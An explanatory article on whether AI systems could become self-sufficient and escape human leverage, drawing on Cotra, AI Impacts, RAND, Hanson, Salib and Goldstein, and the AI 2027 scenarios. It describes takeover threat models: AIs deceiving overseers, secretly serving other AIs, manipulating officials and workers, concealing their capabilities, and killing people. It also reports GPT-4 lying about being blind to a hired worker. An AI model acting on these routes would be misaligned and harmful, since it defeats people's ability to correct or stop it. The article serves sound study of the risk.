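# Loss of control to a superintelligence that builds and maintains its own infrastructure

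## How AI depends on people, and what self-sufficiency would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that depend on people for electricity, cooling, repairs and, after some years, replacement. Some researchers worry that an AI far more capable than any person could end this dependence by directing robots that run power plants, chip factories and data centres, and that people would then lose any control their work had given them. Others think robots that could do this are many decades away. People could also lose control well before such robots are built.

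If every person stopped work tomorrow, electricity would probably fail first. In a Straight Dope question-and-answer column about how long the power would last after a zombie takeover, a writer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms estimated that a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and that many unattended coal plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. This is one person's estimate, and it is old. Nuclear plants typically run for about 500 days between refuellings, so their fuel would last much longer, but their staff look after more than fuel.

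When the grid fails, a data centre (the building that houses the computers) switches to batteries and then to generators. According to Cundall, an engineering consultancy, the cooling plant stops at once while the servers keep producing heat on battery power. Even in the few seconds before the generators start, the servers may slow down or shut off. Generators can cover a longer outage, but they stop when their fuel runs out unless drivers bring more.

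Even if the power stayed on, parts would break. Fortune (2026) reported in August that rapid swings in the power demand of AI data centres make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. With nobody to replace them, more and more of each data centre would stop working. The chips would eventually fail too, over years rather than hours, and the factories that make new ones would be idle.

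The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI. It starts with mines, including the specialised ones that yield quartz pure enough for chipmaking, and the plants that refine what they produce. Other firms build the tools that fabs, the factories that make computer chips, use. These tools include lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Data centres house the finished chips, and power stations and grids supply the electricity. Ships, lorries and aircraft carry materials and equipment between sites.

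The chips and energy that directly support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because each has thousands of components with suppliers of their own. Clara Collier raised this difficulty as moderator of *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk in which it came up repeatedly. The debaters were Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. Engineers who study self-copying machines use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can make without imports. A robot factory that makes every part of its robots except the motors has high closure, but it still can't build robots without imported motors.

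The stack depends on tacit knowledge as well as materials. This is know-how that practitioners have but nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answered that companies will have a profit motive to train AI on such tasks, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

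### Superintelligence without robots

Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. A signatory of an October 2025 public statement against superintelligence research used much the same definition in Asia Times. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter one. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The report leaves out forecasts about robotics, which shows that the path to superintelligence can be described at length with hardly any mention of machines that do physical work.

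An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which leads to better AI, which improves the research further. If the feedback is strong enough, it produces a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months, too quickly for institutions to adapt.

This might happen while robots are still few, because better algorithms can increase AI's effective computing power without any new hardware. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of that power into three factors. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold. More hardware and investment mean more chip factories, buildings and power lines, while better algorithms let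 existing chips do more. If automated researchers fitted five years of algorithmic progress into five months, the same chips could do 243 (3⁵) times as much work without any new robots. Software can also be copied almost instantly, with everything it has learned, whereas each robot has to be manufactured.

It is unclear whether the loop would run that far on software alone. Genewein and colleagues note that each further step may require more research effort than the last, and that growth in finite systems usually levels off in an S-curve long before it approaches a singularity.

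In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra illustrates the disagreement by asking how much faster physical technology would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She measures this in years of progress, at the old human pace, per calendar year. On the fast view, hardly anything changes in the physical world during the software explosion, and then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop does not start until machines have automated physical production as well, so robots and factories multiply visibly before the takeoff is complete, although the whole change still takes only years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff of either kind.

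After a fast takeoff, a superintelligence would still need people to do physical work for a while. In a slow takeoff, this period would mostly disappear, because robots would develop alongside the AI.

The industrial explosion is the physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects this to begin once AI can do the cognitive work that people do. The usual measure of its speed is the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. Wear lengthens this time. If each year the machines built new ones equal to half their number and a tenth of the old ones wore out, the stock would grow by 40% a year and double in just over two years.

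### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes. Published definitions differ mainly in detail. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces this wording.

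An AI system might escape human control by actively undermining the people overseeing it. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on this case and give three conditions for it: the system has the necessary capabilities, it is inclined to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. People might also cede control passively, by relying on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer go back to making them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in its definition of loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, and some consider the extreme ones implausible.

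Under any of these definitions, an AI could be out of control while still needing human workers for maintenance such as changing air filters.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a milestone at which AI would no longer need those workers. She was tired of arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had already arrived, and wanted a target that people could picture. Her AI population consists of AI systems and the chips, power supply, industry and robots that sustain them. It is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until they run into hard physical limits.

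To keep running without people, the machines would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their own equipment. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient and run more copies on the same chips, but those gains would run out, and then they would need new mines, wafers, chip factories, buildings and power sources. To keep growing over many orders of magnitude, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

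The definition covers both what AI systems are able to do and what has actually been deployed. AI systems might be able to run power stations through robots while people still ran them. If everyone then died, Cotra writes, the AIs might struggle to build and deploy the robots quickly enough to save the grid, though they might find some creative solution. These AIs would not count as self-sufficient, because the robots they needed would not yet be in place. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to automate once the ability exists, and thinks that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future, which a definition based on ability alone would hide.

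Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive's report of his post on X, AGI is AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had been loaded into robot bodies. Buterin's test is about ability, since it assumes the AI has robot bodies, while Cotra's requires enough robots to exist already and to be in the right places.

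The machines that maintain an AI's infrastructure need not look like people, or even like robots. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory work that produces tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee does not rule this out but suspects it would need a different kind of technology that might take decades to develop. If it could be developed quickly, the number of humanoid robots would be a poor measure of how near AI was to self-sufficiency.

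### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, but automation will reach it gradually. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy, using farming as her example. Giving up tractors, weeders and tillers would cut output by well over 90%, while removing the people would cut it by 100%. The combine harvesters would sit unused and everyone would starve, as they would have in the year 1000.

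Let Y be a sector's output with people and machines together, M its output with machines alone, and P its output with people alone. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something without people, however slowly and badly (M > 0). They reach parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would (M > P). They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output (M > Y), as in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner. In farming, losing the machines would cut output by more than 90%, because P is less than a tenth of Y, but losing the people would cut it by 100%, because M is still zero. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

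Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole stack, and expects research to cross them first. She thinks AIs produced by automated research would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so automating production would then mainly require deploying those AIs and building enough robots for them to operate.

Self-sufficiency requires more than adequacy in AI production. Machines that could make a few chips a year unaided would be adequate, but if older chips failed faster than new ones arrived, the population would shrink to nothing. Output has to exceed wear in every layer that the others depend on. People probably won't notice when a sector first becomes adequate, because, as Cotra points out about research, nobody would hand the work over to AIs that could only just do it. She expects the start of self-sufficiency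 to be similarly unclear, with a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the stack and nobody can say how replaceable they are.

### Labour leverage and force

Labour leverage is the power people have over AI because it needs their work. Technicians can refuse to replace a failed pump, and drivers can refuse to deliver diesel. People can also use force, such as switching a system off, cutting its electricity, seizing its hardware or bombing the building that houses it. Force works whether or not the system needs anybody's labour.

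Self-sufficiency and safety from attack can exist separately. A self-sufficient AI would not need human workers, but an army still under human command could destroy its power stations. Another AI might depend on human technicians for every repair and yet be beyond the reach of force, because it had copied itself to computers that nobody could find or because a government was guarding its data centres. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks for them. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that supremacy in AI production would come well after bare self-sufficiency, and that by then every country would rely on an entirely automated military, so AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

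Labour leverage also depends on how many people the machines need and whether those people can refuse. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. In their debate, she asked Lee about a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people could keep an AI population going by wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thought it would take far more than a thousand people. Robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the last 1%, and those jobs are scattered across the world, so people would have to be on site at places such as a mine in Chile.

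The number of workers needed matters because tens of millions of people in many countries would be difficult to threaten or bribe all at once. If thousands or hundreds were enough, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep the machines running against everyone else's wishes.

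## The argument that self-sufficient AI would end human leverage

People have labour leverage over AI only for as long as AI systems need human work. The argument that self-sufficiency would end this leverage runs as follows:

1. AI systems run on hardware that needs constant power and wears out.
2. People supply the power and do the repairs and replacements.
3. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a reason to keep enough people alive and willing to work.
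4. Machines could come to do all of that work.
5. An AI that had those machines would no longer have that reason.

If the argument is right, self-sufficiency would remove a restraint on an AI, but it wouldn't give the AI a motive to hurt anyone. An AI that cared about people could keep looking after them once it no longer needed their work, as grown children often do for their parents. The danger arises if a self-sufficient AI also has goals that conflict with what people want, and whether AI systems will have such goals is a separate dispute. Cotra says AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, because otherwise "they would be taking themselves down with us", but does not say that self-sufficiency would lead them to do so.

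### How long AI could run without people

GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts. Making replacements requires a worldwide supply chain with only a few key companies at each step, and other organisations have found those companies' tacit knowledge hard to copy.

Hardware wears out, and at present people replace it. But some losses would affect an AI much sooner than others. Power could fail within hours, while chips last for years, and an AI would not have to use them all at once. If it ran a tenth of the world's chips at a time and each batch lasted six years, the supply would last 60 years, provided the stored chips did not deteriorate. It would need electricity, cooling and repairs throughout, so robots in power stations would matter to its survival long before robots in chip factories did.

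An AI could therefore survive the loss of its human workers well before it was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, but it would risk running out of stores before it learned to make chips.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide for an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a well-known description of a sudden AI takeover in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that people who lost a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI should expect an outcome at least as deadly as "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls ..." within one second.

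In an essay, AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict, which it summarizes as "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). If everyone died in a society like today's, nobody would run the power plants or make new GPUs, and the AI would soon stop running too.

The most obvious of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that such a capable AI could work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI might be able to, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

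The AI might therefore practise tasks such as making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid first. But this is physical work, and AI Impacts thinks people would find it much easier to notice than to tell whether a superintelligence was deceiving them about its goals. People might even ask an AI to practise, for example by having it design self-copying space probes to test whether it could recreate itself. AI Impacts calls this an obviously dangerous request.

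The AI could also enslave the people who have the skills, or persuade them to help, until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts accepts that this would work if all of them cooperated, but thinks winning over so many people in so many countries would be significantly harder than winning over a small group the AI had picked.

The remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument that an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, and it would need to survive to pursue them. Without such goals, it would have less reason to seize resources. But some people commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts does not dismiss the possibility that an AI would do the same.

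The reply about visible rehearsals is the least reassuring of these because it assumes that what people saw would alarm them. If AI companies and chipmakers race to automate, as Cotra expects, an AI would practice openly, in work its owners funded.

A reader who commented on the essay complained more broadly that it does little to answer how long a power-seeking AI would need people. The reader wrote that the answer is obviously more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how much more. In the reader's view, the essay does little to answer this because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions such as storing chips.

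Yudkowsky's scenario also avoids the problem that AI Impacts describes. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would find it easy to "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure", with nanotechnology as his usual example, and in his scenario it kills people only after doing so. He and AI Impacts can therefore agree that an AI needs upkeep, but they disagree about how quickly and quietly it could replace the people who provide it. AI Impacts has a good argument against an attack that starts from today's economy, but the argument has little bearing on an AI that has already built its own infrastructure.

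### RAND's study of extinction

Needing people would limit what an AI could accomplish, as well as what it had reason to attempt. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, encountered this limit when they tried to work out in detail how an AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer (2025), the scientist who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

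Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count any catastrophe that left survivors.

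RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but the report could not rule out extinction through pathogens or geoengineering. It concluded that none of these could cause extinction by accident. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need to do without people because killing everyone is difficult. Even after society had begun to collapse, the AI would have to keep acting against the survivors while its human helpers were dying too.

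This last requirement is weaker than self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. The AI would only have to keep running until it had finished. It might do that with stored fuel, spare parts and a modest number of robots, if its goals did not require it to exist afterwards.

Vermeer concludes that the possibility of extinction does not justify stopping AI development, though he supports research on AI safety. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that extinction was the wrong threshold for the study to use, because humanity can lose control long before it goes extinct. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. An AI might likewise take control by making resistance look pointless, and it could then pursue any other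 goals, including human extinction, without having to hurry.

The reply is strong when the concern is loss of control, because an AI can need people alive without having a reason to obey them. Slave owners depended on the work of the people they enslaved but did not take orders from them. An AI that held power while people still maintained its machines would have good reason to keep them fed, but no reason to let them switch it off.

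### When the last 1% of the work is indispensable

Suppose machines did 99% of the work in the AI production stack and the remaining workers went on strike. If people and machines did interchangeable jobs, output would fall by 1%, and an AI could ignore the strike. But output would eventually fall to zero if every task were necessary. For example, a chip factory that has automated everything except the repair of one kind of vacuum pump will stop when enough of those pumps have failed. Such a factory has not even reached what Cotra calls adequacy.

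Real production lies between these extremes, but Lee's example of robots that do 99% of a job and still need someone on site suggests that much of the stack is closer to the second. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to how much leverage people have left. That share could rise from 50% to 99% without weakening a strike at all, and automating the final 1% could then end the leverage entirely.

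A strike might not hurt the AI for long. It would give the AI a reason to learn to repair pumps itself, and the AI could use spares in the meantime. Workers would have the most leverage in jobs that an AI could not learn quickly and whose products it could not store.

A strike also becomes harder to sustain as the number of workers needed falls. Suppose 100 million people have the necessary skills. If an AI needed 20 million of them, it would have too few workers once more than four in five refused. If it needed only 5,000, the strike would have to be almost unanimous, because the AI could continue as long as one person in 20,000 agreed to work.

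Some of the few thousand might simply want the money, and others might not know whom they were working for. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. Testers had set the task, and solving a puzzle is much simpler than maintaining a power station, but the example shows that a hired worker may know very little about an employer. A few thousand people could also be forced to live and work under guard at a handful of sites. Cotra adds that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

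A small group of specialists whom nobody can replace may still bargain better than a crowd, because each member matters and they can agree more easily. But the leverage would then belong to those specialists. They could use it to get high pay or protection for their families, and everyone else would have to hope that they had wider aims.

### Hanson's objection: no project can replace the world economy

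Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any single project could take over all the work it depends on. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) discusses imagined futures of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, in which some part of the economy depends unusually little on the rest. Its examples include human-level AI, space colonies and nanotechnology. Hanson argues that the worldwide division of labour made people rich, and he suspects that "we won't let it go for a long time to come". In the paper's first version, he concedes that self-sufficiency is physically possible. He suggests that it appeals to people because they still picture the ideal home as a small tribe that provides for itself.

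Hanson returned to the subject in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether AI would improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, then quickly deliver technology that would take people decades, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson describes the claim he rejects as one in which a small project's machine, unnoticed in a basement, becomes able to take over the world within a weekend.

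To test the idea, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as big ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He does not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea.

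Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with Engelbart and proposed the appearance of human brains instead, an innovation that did let one species take over. He thought the most important factors were how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement and how much each success helps with the next. Engelbart's loop was weak by these measures because better software did not change the programmers' brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to make further improvements.

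Faster thinking answers only part of Hanson's objection. An AI running as millions of copies might form its own large community of tool builders, but many of the small insights come from using tools on real materials, and experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. Hanson's argument is strongest against a small project that tries to leave the world economy and rebuild it in private.

This objection is much weaker against automation that spreads through the existing economy. Robots could replace the miners, drivers and technicians one job at a time, in the same mines and factories, while the companies went on buying from one another. The division of labour would continue without people. A self-sufficient AI population of the kind Cotra describes could arise this way without any single project making everything it needed.

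### Would an AI that needs nobody still trade?

Hanson's emphasis on the division of labour also raises a doubt about the argument's final step. People who could grow their own food usually buy it, and an AI that could do all its own maintenance might likewise gain by paying people to do some of it. If so, it would have a reason to keep them around.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have built the most detailed model of this. They start with people and a moderately powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs they assign are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

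| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

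The table leaves out an AI's need for upkeep. If an AI's attack killed the workers it relied on, victory might be worth just 500 instead of 5,000, and the AI would do better to leave people alone, provided that they did the same. But people would still gain by attacking, so an AI that expected this would get nothing by holding back and would fight as long as fighting left it anything at all. Dependence on human work therefore does much less to restrain an AI that expects people to replace it than one they are content to leave running.

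A law against deleting AI systems might not remove this fear. Salib and Goldstein model such a law as a transfer to an AI that obeys while people exploit it. The AI would rather fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and people would rather leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. With 5,000, for example, the AI could get 1,500 and people could keep 3,500. People would also find it hard to convince the AI that they would keep the law in force.

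Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can trade. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total passes 5,000, and peace is worth more than a successful attack. Mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, but cooperation is now worth far more.

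This result holds only if the players are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With δ at 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If people thought each exchange carried a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI would stop needing them and leave them with nothing, attacking at once would be better for them in this model.

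Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still sell their labor to an AI that did every job better than they did. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a task is best left to whoever gives up least by doing it. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to tend its server racks, because controlling robots would use computing power it could use to find primes. In exchange, it could give them something it could produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

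A self-sufficient AI would gain from employing people only if it were short of something they don't use. People don't need AI chips, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by employing people for maintenance. But people need energy to live, and an AI that was short of energy would do the maintenance itself, since by assumption it would use less energy than they would. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

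Even if people still traded with a self-sufficient AI, the trade would give them much less leverage than they have now. Suppose Alice pays Betty to do her taxes. If Betty refuses, Alice does them herself and is $200 worse off. Betty could ask for far more if Alice were unable to do them. A self-sufficient AI could manage without people, as Alice can manage without Betty, so the most people could threaten to do is raise its costs somewhat.

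Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples helps to separate this loss from the power that people would keep. Suppose people and an AI could fight over a stock of resources. War would destroy 20% of it and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so war is worth 40% of the stock to each. Neither will accept less than that in a settlement, so people can hold out for up to 60%. If the AI could use only half of what it won, because it would have lost its human workers, war would be worth 20% to it and people could hold out for up to 80%. If machines then took over the work, the limit would fall back to 60%, and people would have lost the 20 points that came from their labour. The remaining 60% would depend on their ability to make war destructive, and they would lose that as well if the AI became strong enough to win easily.

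A settlement reached while the AI still needed workers would be hard to keep, because the AI could demand better terms once it no longer needed them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) identifies sudden shifts in power as a likely cause of conflict because neither side can credibly promise how it will behave when it is stronger. He also expects the two sides to misjudge each other, since AI capabilities are difficult to measure. An AI close to self-sufficiency would have reason to hide how close it was, and people who suspected this would have reason to act while it still needed them.

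## Scenarios of the change from human to robot labour

People's leverage in a conflict with an AI would depend on what robots could already do when the conflict began. Several writers have tried to work out a likely order of events by writing it as a story. They have to decide who builds each factory, who pays for it and why nobody stops it, which can expose steps that don't fit together. But a consistent story may still be unlikely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The ending might be more likely than that, because other events could also lead to it.

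The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project. The team wrote the story one period at a time up to an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that it persuades through narrative technique. His criticism is a good reason not to treat the story as a probability estimate, but it doesn't settle whether the steps are consistent with one another.

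### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person, and there are signs that it is deceiving its overseers. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because the evidence of deception is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

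In the *AI 2027* scenario, people still do nearly all the world's physical work in December 2027, and they could probably still "pull the plug". The superintelligence, Agent-5, considers an open coup too risky, so it makes itself useful to officials by giving them better advice than any human adviser could and doing them a few discreet favours. Many of them talk to it for hours a day and would hate to lose it. According to the scenario, December was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

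In the scenario AI 2027, the American AI Agent-5 persuades the US military in 2028 that China is building dangerous new weapons, while China's AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 tells them step by step how to build the factories, through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the zones' output is used to build more factories, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month.

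The workers could still stop this by walking out, and outside suppliers could stop it by withholding shipments. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the notes to *AI 2027* that the new robot economy depends on shipments from the human one. In the story, nobody uses this leverage because the pay is good and nothing terrible has happened.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Governments believe it will serve both nations, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs. Zones spread around the world. A few people still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap, while the rest live on a generous state income or do their jobs only as a formality. A strike would achieve little, and everyone knows that the machines would win a fight. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its expansion,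 Consensus-1 kills almost all of them.

The story gives no total for the number of robots by then, but a rough estimate is possible. If output doubled every year after 2028, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. The notes suggest that the whole economy speeds up by a factor of about 30, which would mean doubling every seven or eight months. If robot output grew that fast, the total would be about 46 million. Either figure is roughly one robot for every hundred workers in the world, though a robot that runs day and night might replace several people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain AI, so this many robots might be enough to take over AI's own supply chain. It is much harder to see how they could make nearly everyone's work unnecessary by late 2029, even with software doing all the office jobs.

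People in this story lose control of the AI about a year before robot production reaches a million a month, and about two and a half years before the AI kills them. The supply of robots determines when the AI can do without people, but people lose the ability to correct it long before then.

### How fast the factories could change

The speed of the robot build-out is a guess. Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from how quickly countries converted their factories in the Second World War and assumed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, Kokotajlo argued that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary ones, which suggests that human managers are far from the limit. He added that if Elon Musk can do it twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence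 should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

This argument relies on better management, which can't make concrete set five times faster. Kokotajlo replies that wartime planners faced such delays too, so the wartime figure already includes them. But dividing that figure by five assumes that all the delays shrink together. If a fifth of the time went on processes that nobody could hurry, a fivefold speed-up would require everything else to take no time at all.

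Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes a slower alternative in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If limited computing power slows AI research, and building times and regulations slow automation, then AI and the economy might advance together over decades. Alexander replies that smarter researchers would get more out of the same chips, which addresses the limit on research but not the time construction takes.

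The forecast dates for *AI 2027* have changed several times. The title refers to the year its authors thought most likely for AGI when they published, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's own median moved to 2028 during the writing and later to 2029. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. All these dates are for software milestones, which a company could reach without owning any robots.

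### Plan A and the capped robot economy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which describes what it thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make AI safe.

The plan in *AI 2040* confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can see the robots, and limits growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. At that rate production doubles every six months, which is still slower than *AI 2040* expects without a limit. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, about one for every two workers in the country. Companies want more than that, so a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000, over six times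 the $30,000 that Binder uses as an example purchase price.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains why both America and China would want a cap. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years, and China would have good reason to fear it. The cap would also make it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal collapsed.

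The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by an admirer of the plan, says the robotics forecasts should have been explained in more detail. This is a significant gap, since a limit of 80 million robots has no effect if companies can't make that many.

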